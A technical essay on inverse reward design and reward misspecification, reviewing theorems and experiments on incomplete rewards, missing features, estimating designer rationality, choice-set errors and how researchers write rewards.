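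Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

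Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and the specified reward simply adds revenue and engagement. One path it could follow is this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Specified reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The specified reward rises throughout. True utility rises at first, so a short trial would be reassuring, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

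Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then for any $u$, however low, any continuous reward that increases in the attributes it mentions, and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that if the omitted attribute can fall below it, optimising the reward eventually brings utility down to $u$ or lower.

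In the proof, compactness guarantees that one state in the set has the highest specified reward. The robot can get a higher reward than that by shifting a little more from the omitted attribute to one that the reward includes. A robot that keeps improving its reward must therefore end up outside the set, where utility is below $u$. The authors also prove the converse, that without compactness someone could construct an incomplete reward that the robot maximises while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

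Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if each attribute has diminishing returns. They define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1},$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of the attribute and $C$ measures the use of resources. This is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on the attribute. It is enough that sensitivity never rises and falls towards zero as the attribute grows, that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the marginal resource cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum.

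These conditions seem plausible for many things people care about, but omitting an attribute is ruinous only if it competes for resources with the attributes in the reward and can fall a long way. On the recommendation platform, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the losses begin.

IRD's uncertainty doesn't take it outside the theorem. Suppose the agent has a finite list of candidate rewards $\tilde U_i$, each continuous and increasing in the same $J$ attributes. An agent that plans for the average is optimising one function of those attributes. So is an agent that plans for the worst case:

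$$\tilde U_{\min}(s) = \min_i \tilde U_i(s).$$

This minimum is also continuous and increasing in the $J$ attributes, and it does not depend on any others. A cautious agent may balance revenue and engagement more carefully, but it will still sacrifice well-being for both.

### Remedies for an incomplete reward

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. If the robot doesn't change diversity or well-being, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in true utility. But the robot must then avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, and Rob can't follow an instruction to leave something alone if he can't distinguish it from dirt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention attempts to limit changes to the world as a whole, which they expect to remain difficult to do reliably.

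Another remedy is for the person to revise the reward as the work goes on. Without further assumptions, the person can guarantee the best result only by switching the robot off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue. A better guarantee requires assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only to increase the ones in the reward. The person can then choose the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity for the reward, let the robot work briefly, and choose again.

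On the recommendation platform, sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement and about 0.083 for the other two attributes, so revenue and engagement are the right ones to reward. The designers' mistake is never revising that choice. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal, so trading one attribute for another no longer produces a gain.

The strongest result combines the two remedies. If each new reward covers the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed, the process converges on the best feasible state. But someone has to notice that well-being is falling and react before the robot has gone too far. A single written reward doesn't provide that supervision, no matter how well the agent interprets it.

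### Giving the agent raw observations

Defenders of IRD can reply that nobody needs to write a complete list of features. Alice can install a camera without thinking of lava, and a camera feed is much easier to supply than a reward that covers every terrain. The experiment with 50 numbers supports this reply. The resulting mistakes are also easier to notice, because a robot that is wary of everything unfamiliar will annoy its owner, while one that can't see lava will seem fine until it encounters some.

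Using a camera is still a choice about what to measure. It may not register heat or a smell of gas, and no sensor on a recommendation platform measures community well-being. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that AI systems are largely limited to optimising what people can measure, so they often end up with shallow measures of value. Raw observations make it less likely that something important is missing, but they can't rule it out.

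The bigger problem is the amount of evidence the robot needs. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes a dilemma in which designers often can't define everything that may matter, but networks that learn their own features tend to pick up accidental correlations and can then behave arbitrarily badly in new conditions. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot might conclude instead that she likes upright cups or curved paths. The more numbers are used to describe each state, the more human input the robot needs to rule out such explanations.

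*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compared a network working from raw input with one given ready-made features on small artificial problems. The network working from raw input needed more demonstrations to match the other's accuracy, and approached it as the number of demonstrations grew. The test favoured the ready-made features, since the true reward was calculated directly from them. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm handed over a coffee mug in a scene described by 19 numbers, only some of which mattered to any one person. A method that was not told which numbers mattered needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that was.

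An IRD agent that has only one written reward can't collect more demonstrations. Whatever that reward leaves undetermined stays at the prior, and a larger feature space leaves more undetermined. Suppose the weights are independent under the prior, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a new cell differs from familiar terrain by one unit on a single lava indicator, its reward has a standard deviation of 1. If it instead differs by one unit in each of the 47 independent directions that three familiar terrains leave open in a 50-number space, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{47}$, or about 6.9. A worst-case planner would keep well away from such a cell, even if it were only dirt in unusual light.

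*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* puts a lower bound on the information that a safe reward requires. It considers a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward $\hat r$ over outcomes, when the true reward is $r^*$, and proves that performance can stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ only if

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

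The left side is the number of bits that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average probability that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ could bring it about. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises a reward unrelated to it. In typical cases, $D$ grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The fraction in front is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify, since most of them will be unattainable. For a software agent, the authors suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that the designer might need to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

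If IRD turns Alice's message into a single reward and maximises it, the bound applies to that reward too, because no processing of her message can add information about what she wants. However, the bound depends on the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. People's wants are not independent, since someone who dislikes one lava pit will dislike the next. The paper also proves a version in which whole groups of outcomes share a reward, and argues that the required information would still be enormous. But this version still treats the groups as independent of one another, and a good prior could link them. The result is therefore a stronger argument against starting with no assumptions about a huge space than against using such a space at all. It also does not cover an agent whose reward people keep updating.

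A compromise is to give the robot raw observations and have people teach it the features that matter. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person guides a robot arm from states where a feature is strong to states where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. Each state should have at least as much of the feature as any later one, so ten states provide 45 comparisons. This method took less data than learning a reward from raw observations, and its rewards generalised better. The later study by Bobu and colleagues also had the robot learn all its features from scratch. Learning features this way usually worked better than the raw-observation method, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

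Nobody can teach a missing feature until somebody notices that it is missing, and rich observations can make it harder to notice. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, warn that a highly expressive representation may explain a person's behaviour with the wrong features, so nothing appears to be missing.

In the coffee-mug experiment, Hwang and colleagues also tested two ways to narrow a large space, using a language model to decide which of the 19 numbers were relevant. One method set the other numbers to zero, so any relevant number dropped by mistake became an unrepresented feature. The other kept all the numbers and penalised the learner for depending on those marked irrelevant. Both worked well with perfect answers about relevance. With the language model's imperfect answers, zeroing numbers did badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while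 the penalty still beat using no relevance information. For IRD, this suggests giving a doubtful feature's weight a prior concentrated near zero instead of leaving the feature out, since later evidence can still correct a small weight.

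## Whether the agent can notice that a feature is missing

Defenders of learned rewards reply that if the agent's features leave out something a person cares about, no weighting of those features will explain what she does. An agent that could measure this poor fit could trust its conclusions less or ask for help. Errors in the feature list would then be easy to notice, which was one of the three tests for whether a new hand-written input improves on the old one.

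Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They point out that a robot can keep a full probability distribution over candidate rewards and still fail, because the distribution represents uncertainty about which candidate is right but not about whether any of them is. They count IRD among the methods with this weakness.

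### Estimating beta instead of fixing it

In the designer model, the rationality parameter $\beta$ is a number that somebody picks in advance. Bobu and colleagues use the same exponential model for demonstrations, but the robot estimates $\beta$ together with the weights:

$$P(w, \beta \mid \xi) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)}{\int \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \phi(\xi')\big)\, d\xi'}\; P(w, \beta).$$

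Suppose that on the two-route map Rob registers lava as dirt, and every candidate reward he considers subtracts 1 per step. Alice leads him along the long route to avoid the lava. As far as Rob can measure, she took 7 steps where 4 would have done. The model gives this choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{3\beta})$, which is 50% at $\beta = 0$ and 4.7% at $\beta = 1$, so the best explanation available to him is that she chose at random ($\beta = 0$). If she had led him along the short route, the probability of her choice at $\beta = 1$ would have been 95%, and a high $\beta$ would have fitted best.

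Bobu and colleagues treat a low estimate of $\beta$ as a sign that the robot's features don't explain Alice's input, though it could also mean that she is careless, and the method cannot tell the two apart. When the estimate is low, the robot automatically learns less from her. At $\beta = 0$, every candidate gives her choice the same probability, so the posterior over weights equals the prior. The designers can also set a threshold so that the robot stops to ask for clarification or discards the input if the most likely $\beta$ is below it under every candidate.

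The estimate is only meaningful if the weights have a fixed overall size, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore only allow weight vectors of length 1.

### Twelve people and a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues tested this on demonstrations by having 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights for these features and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100.

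| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high $\beta$, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, and the lowest values of $\beta$ |
| The same, from another starting position | No | After some demonstrations, a high $\beta$ for avoiding the laptop |
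| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The first two rows are what the researchers hoped for. The third is the most worrying, because some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot had a feature correlated with the missing one, and it confidently inferred the wrong explanation. Other people did not avoid the laptop, and their paths gave low estimates. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still slightly favoured the laptop explanation, though with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

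The last row shows the opposite error. By the robot's measure, the ideal movement lowers the cup to table height at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked like a poor fit even though the robot had the right feature.

The estimates also depend on how carefully people demonstrate. In the laptop test, $\beta$ peaked at 100 for one good demonstration but at about 1 for all 12 together, because two people came too close to the laptop. If the designer sets the threshold too high, the agent will mistake ordinary sloppiness for a missing feature.

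### Pushing the arm

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for learning from physical corrections. For example, a woman might push a robot arm away from her body in a way that also brings it closer to the table. A robot with no feature for distance to people would infer that she wants the arm to stay low.

But if that were her aim, she would have pushed straight down. So the robot compares her push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed its measured features by the same amount:

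$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight the model gives to her effort. An efficient push gives a high estimate, and a push with a lot of wasted force gives a low one. The robot then adjusts its weights as usual, but scales the adjustment by the probability that its features explain the push.

To learn which values of $\hat\beta$ count as low, the researchers told 12 people to push the robot's arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, and recorded the pushes. They then recalculated the estimates while varying which features the robot had, so that the same push could be explicable in one analysis and inexplicable in another. Estimates were significantly higher for explicable pushes (p = 0.002). The inexplicable pushes still changed the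 robot's known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that people didn't intend to teach it.

A second study, also with 12 participants, let the robot learn as it worked. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the ideal movement and those of the actual one. When the feature was missing, estimating $\beta$ gave significantly lower regret than holding it fixed (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference, so the extra caution did little harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning.

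This is good evidence that an agent can limit the damage from a missing feature. However, the robot only avoids learning something false, and it still does not learn what the person wanted. The calibration is also another hand-made input, which Bobu and colleagues cannot yet automate. It is fairly easy to supply, though, because researchers can create realistic examples by deleting features from a list they already have.

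### Asking the person to teach the feature

Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which Bobu and Tomlin developed with two co-authors, uses a low estimate as the trigger for a repair. The procedure is as follows:

1. A person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates $\beta$ from the correction.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
3. If it is below, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature with several of the guided movements described earlier, called feature traces.
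4. It trains a small neural network to give each state a feature value that falls along every trace, with similar values at the start of all traces and similar values at the end.
5. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then returns to the original correction and uses it to set that weight.

The last step is sensible, because the correction that made no sense under the old features is probably good evidence about the new one.

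Bobu and Tomlin compared this method with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was distance to the laptop, distance to the table, or a measure of personal space around a human. The network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states against 39. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data and produced better movements on 100 randomly chosen pairs of start and goal.

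Twelve people with technical backgrounds but no experience of the method then taught the same three features in a simulator, using ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features still beat the competing network, even though that network had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

These experiments test whether people can teach the robot a missing feature, not whether the robot can notice that one is missing. The researchers knew which feature was missing and told the participants what to teach. Outside the laboratory, the estimate has to fall below the threshold because a feature is missing, and the person has to work out which one. Bobu and Tomlin acknowledge that someone may be unable to teach an abstract feature such as comfort even if she knows it is missing.

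The new feature must also be a function of what the robot already senses, which in most of these experiments was 27 position coordinates. If Rob's sensors give the same readings for lava and dirt, no number of traces will separate them.

### Targeted questions about features on the list

Two papers from 2026 pursue a related idea, but look for features that the robot has and the person neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

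$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

If $\beta_i$, the person's attention to feature $i$, is near zero, every value of the feature's reward weight $w_i$ explains the demonstrations equally well. The robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the feature or wasn't attending to it, so it names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. It uses simulations of demonstrators who do and don't care about the feature to decide how much variation across demonstrations is suspicious.

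In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Rewards got slightly worse when people received no guidance or only watched the robot's current plan. But much of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. With the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

In Merker and colleagues' method, the person chooses between two movements. Across 20 simulated configurations, it beat the standard approach by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, the flat prior on neglected features and a prompt naming the neglected feature each improved the reward, and using both worked best. For this study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, when the robot wrongly classed a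 well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse reward.

Merker and colleagues allow for candidate features that people write by hand, that a robot learns, or that a language model extracts from a description of the task. In their simulations, the researchers wrote the list themselves, with four relevant features and four distractors. A language model could well include lava when Alice doesn't think of it, but the robot still couldn't ask about any feature missing from the list.

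A feature can also be on the list but measure the wrong thing. In one kitchen demonstration, the stove feature was the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still register a comfortable distance. More questions about that feature would not have revealed the mistake.

### One written reward always fits

All these methods rely on input that could fit badly. An IRD agent has one written reward, which Alice wrote in the agent's own features, so the specified reward $\tilde w$ is normally one of the candidates for the intended reward.

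Consider the candidate that says Alice wants exactly what she wrote. An agent that pursues $\tilde w$ in training collects at least as much reward, as measured by $\tilde w$, as an agent that pursues anything else. Under this candidate, she therefore made the best possible choice, and raising $\beta$ can only improve the fit or leave it unchanged:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta} \log P(\tilde w \mid w = \tilde w, \tilde M, \beta) \;=\; \tilde w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\!\left[\tilde w^\top \tilde\phi(v)\right] \;\ge\; 0,$$

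where $v$ is a reward drawn from the choice set with the probabilities in the designer model. The threshold rule requires a low $\beta$ under every candidate, and the evidence never lowers it under this one.

This holds whichever feature is missing. Alice may have spent a week in the mock living rooms failing to find a reward that kept Rob away from something he can't sense, and then settled for a poor compromise. Rob would still treat that compromise as a perfect expression of her wishes.

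There are two exceptions. The fit can be poor if the list of candidates leaves out the reward Alice wrote, as when she wrote −10 for lava and the agent considered only 0 and +10, but this reveals a gap in the prior rather than a missing feature. The agent might also interpret her reward using different features from the ones she used, as in the classifier version of Lavaland.

The 2026 methods only partly transfer to IRD. Their variance test requires at least two demonstrations, and IRD has a single reward. But IRD hardly needs that test, because the record of the training environment already shows which features never varied there. Asking Alice targeted questions about those features would suit IRD well. Her answers would settle the weight of lava, but only if Rob can detect lava.

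### Evidence that would expose the gap

The agent can notice a missing feature only if it has several pieces of evidence that no single set of weights can explain together. Suppose Rob still registers lava as dirt. Alice can write either −1 or +1 per step, and Rob considers the same two values as candidates. On a plain two-route map, she writes −1 and he takes the 4-step route. Later, on a map where the short route crosses lava, he starts along that route and she steers him onto the 7-step one. The two maps look the same to him. The table gives the probability of the evidence under the candidate that fits it best.

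| Evidence | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written reward | 50% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| The written reward and the correction | 25% | 4.5% | 0.25% |

The written reward alone favours a high $\beta$. After the correction, the best estimate of $\beta$ is zero, because Alice has made opposite choices in what Rob takes to be the same situation. One contradiction is weak evidence, favouring $\beta = 0$ over $\beta = 1$ by about 5.5 to one. A second such contradiction would raise the ratio to about 31 to one.

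Besides corrections, the agent could get evidence of a missing feature from rewards that Alice writes separately for several training environments. It could check whether one set of weights explains them all. It has to test the rewards jointly because each would fit perfectly on its own. A log of the drafts she rejected might also help, and would take her very little effort to keep.

The evidence has to be varied as well as plentiful. If every lava map also had more grass along the short route, Rob could attribute her correction to the grass, just as the robot arm attributed people's care for their own bodies to the laptop. A more flexible reward function makes such explanations easier to find. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem, since an expressive set of candidates will nearly always contain one that fits a single input. Giving an IRD agent raw observations therefore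 makes missing features rarer, but the agent needs more evidence to notice those that remain.

This evidence exists only after a person has reacted to the missing feature. If the training environment contains no lava and Alice never thinks of it, nothing she writes or does there depends on lava. The first sign of trouble would come after deployment, when Rob is already walking towards the lava, and only if someone is there to correct him.

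## When the model of the designer is wrong

Even an agent that can measure everything Alice cares about may misinterpret the reward she writes. The correct interpretation depends on what else she could have written, where she tested the reward and what kinds of mistakes she makes. IRD relies on its model of the designer for all of this.

### What the model assumes about Alice

The model makes five assumptions about her:

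- A single number, $\beta$, describes how reliably she picks good rewards, and the agent has the right value for it.
- She chose from a known choice set and considered everything in it.
- She wrote the reward for a known training environment.
- She could predict how the agent would behave there under each reward she might have written. In the 2017 version, she expects a nearly optimal planner.
- Her errors are independent, so she has no habit that draws her to the same kind of bad reward again and again.

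Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede the last point. They left systematically biased errors, and tests of the model on people, to future work.

### A penalty she had no way to write

An error in the choice set can undo the benefit of IRD. Suppose the training map is the two-route map with lava on its short route. Alice wants a lava weight of −10, but her software has no setting for lava. She can only penalize Rob for each step, so she sets a weight of −1 per step, and he takes the short route.

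Rob wrongly assumes that she could also have written a reward with −10 for lava. He starts with 50% probability on each of two lava weights, −10 and 0, and uses $\beta = 1$. As in the earlier calculation on this map, under the designer model she leaves lava out with probability about 0.0009 if its true weight is −10, and about 0.95 if it is 0. After seeing her reward, Rob therefore lowers his probability for −10 from 50% to about 0.1%.

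With the correct choice set, it stays at 50%, because Alice had only one reward available and would have written it whatever she thought of lava. The same is true if she could choose among several step costs that all send Rob down the short route.

The difference changes what Rob does. At 50%, the average lava weight is −5, so the short route is worth −9 and even an agent that plans for the average takes the long route. At 0.1%, that agent walks through the lava. It loses 7 units if lava is as bad as Alice thinks and gains 3 if lava is harmless, for an average loss of 2 per trip under the original 50–50 odds. A literal agent would also have taken the short route, so IRD with the wrong choice set does no better or worse here than following the reward literally.

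Rob could hedge by using $\beta = 0.1$, which would keep about 37% probability on −10 even with the same wrong choice set. He could also allow for uncertainty about the choice set. If he gives a 10% chance that the software had no lava setting, he keeps 9.5% on −10 at $\beta = 1$, which is enough to make a worst-case planner go round the lava.

### Five kinds of choice-set error

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies such errors in general. It gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging. So the choice set should contain only the options a person considered. Even if Alice's software had a lava setting, Rob would draw the wrong conclusion if she never thought of using it.

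"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" classifies errors by whether the best option was really open to the person and by how the set of options the agent assumed compares with the real one. It excludes cases where the person picks something the agent thought impossible, because the agent would notice the error and could fall back on a safe policy, which leaves five combinations.

| Was the best option open to the person? | The agent's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
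|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

Regret here is how much worse the agent does than it would have with the correct choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

Freedman and colleagues measured this in four simulated grid worlds, each 20 cells by 20. The robot starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The reward depends on lava, reaching the goal and time. The robot knows the weight of the goal and has to infer the other two from a demonstration. For each class of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in one set, and the robot interpreted it using the other.

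Median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to its route. But regret was sometimes much higher, reaching 24.7 in the worst class. The maximum was 1.6 when the best option was missing and the agent's set was too large.

The worst class is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the agent assumes she had. In one example, a person has only two paths, both terrible, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set leaves out the path she rejected and includes several shorter ones with less lava. Compared with those, she seems to have chosen a long route through lava on purpose, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. Rob makes the same kind of mistake about the software, since the reward Alice wrote is the worse of the two he thinks she could choose from.

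The small figures in the first two rows cancel exactly, and a theorem explains why. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two sets, $X$ and $Y$, and the agent is as likely to mistake $X$ for $Y$ as the reverse. Let $R(X)$ be the true reward the agent earns after interpreting the person's choice with set $X$. When $X$ is the real set and the agent assumes $Y$, regret is $R(X) - R(Y)$. When the sets are swapped, regret is $R(Y) - R(X)$, so the average is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to Alice, because she would have written the penalty if she could. It also requires designers to err equally often in both directions.

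Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since this makes the worst class less likely. This is sensible for overlapping sets, but Rob's set was already too large, and his probability for −10 depends heavily on how many rewards of each kind somebody happens to list. Adding a reward that values lava at +10 raises that probability only to about 0.2%. If his set instead held a thousand rewards that lead to the short route and one that leads to the long route, the probability would be 32%, since Alice could then easily have ended up with a short-route reward by accident.

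These experiments used demonstrations from simulated people, not written rewards. Freedman and colleagues do include written rewards among the kinds of feedback for which the agent has to guess the choice set. With a written reward, engineers can at least check which settings the software offers, though not which ones Alice considered.

### A written reward as pretend demonstrations

Most research on wrong models of people concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. This research is relevant to IRD because of the approximation that treats a specified reward as $\beta$ pretend demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. IRD's model of the designer can therefore be wrong in some of the same ways. If the record of the training environment is wrong, or the agent Alice tested didn't plan as well as the model assumes, the pretend demonstrations show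 behaviour that she never saw.

The approximation also changes the choice set. The agent now compares the behaviour with every path through the training environment, as if Alice could have written a reward for any of them. On the two-route map, this again gives 0.0009 if lava is −10, and Rob again ends up at 0.1%. An agent that uses this approximation makes the choice-set error whenever Alice would have preferred a path that her software could not have produced.

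### How far a small error can spread

Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the model of a person is guaranteed to cause only a small error in the inferred reward under certain conditions, but not in general. Where those conditions hold, more accurate models of people would steadily make agents safer.

The negative result applies whenever actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Each action in the demonstrations is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unlikely demonstrations.

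In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter $\theta$ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She follows the model perfectly unless $\theta$ is below 0.001, in which case she is about a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval around the number the agent happened to observe. The observation is then overwhelming evidence that $\theta$ is below 0.001, but an agent with the standard model cannot infer this. If the interval is narrow enough, the deviation barely changes her overall behaviour. They consider such a case unlikely in practice because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

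Their positive result rules out quirks like this with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. If this holds for both the real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\big\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

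where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that if a person misjudges how her actions affect the world, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

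where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\Delta_P$ is the size of her misjudgement and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the number multiplying $\Delta_P$ is 100,000.

In experiments, by contrast, smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The researchers found this with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated randomness. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. But the unknown reward in these tests was a single number, such as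 the position of the pad, so the inference had few ways to go wrong.

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate take a stricter approach, asking which errors in a model of behaviour still let an agent with unlimited data find a reward equivalent to the true one. Equivalent could mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order.

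| Assumed model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| She always acts optimally | None | None |
| Better actions are exponentially likelier (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| She trades reward against keeping her actions random (maximum causal entropy) | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

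A person who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula, but an agent that uses the formula still learns which policies are best. This is a good argument for modelling people as noisy.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Suppose an agent believes an action leads to dirt 90% of the time and to lava 10% of the time. A reward of +1 for dirt and −9 for lava then averages zero, so it leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0 for both. If the true chance of lava is 20%, the first reward averages −1. Multiplying both its values by 100 still gives an average of zero at 10%, but gives −100 at 20%. The agent can't tell these rewards apart, so a small error in the odds can make it very wrong about the reward.

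Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. It finds that an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. It also criticises the distance that Hong and colleagues use, because two rewards with tiny values and opposite signs are very close by that measure even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

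The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over a very large space of rewards, while Hong and colleagues consider average errors and assume that the data determine a single reward. An IRD agent's errors are much more limited when it has only a few weights and a prior that keeps them moderate. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward.

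Their reassuring result about $\beta$ also doesn't carry over to IRD. With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ only changes the scale of the inferred reward. With one written reward, $\beta$ determines how far the agent moves from its prior, which is why Rob still gave the true lava weight a probability of 37% at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.1% at $\beta = 1$.

### How people write rewards

The theory can't show how wrong the designer model is about real designers. The best evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

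They then watched 30 people with training in the field, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated creature. The creature should avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners of a small grid. Participants had an hour to assign one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

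When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for IRD, because a reward that works in some settings and fails in others is better treated as evidence of the designer's goal than as a definition of it.

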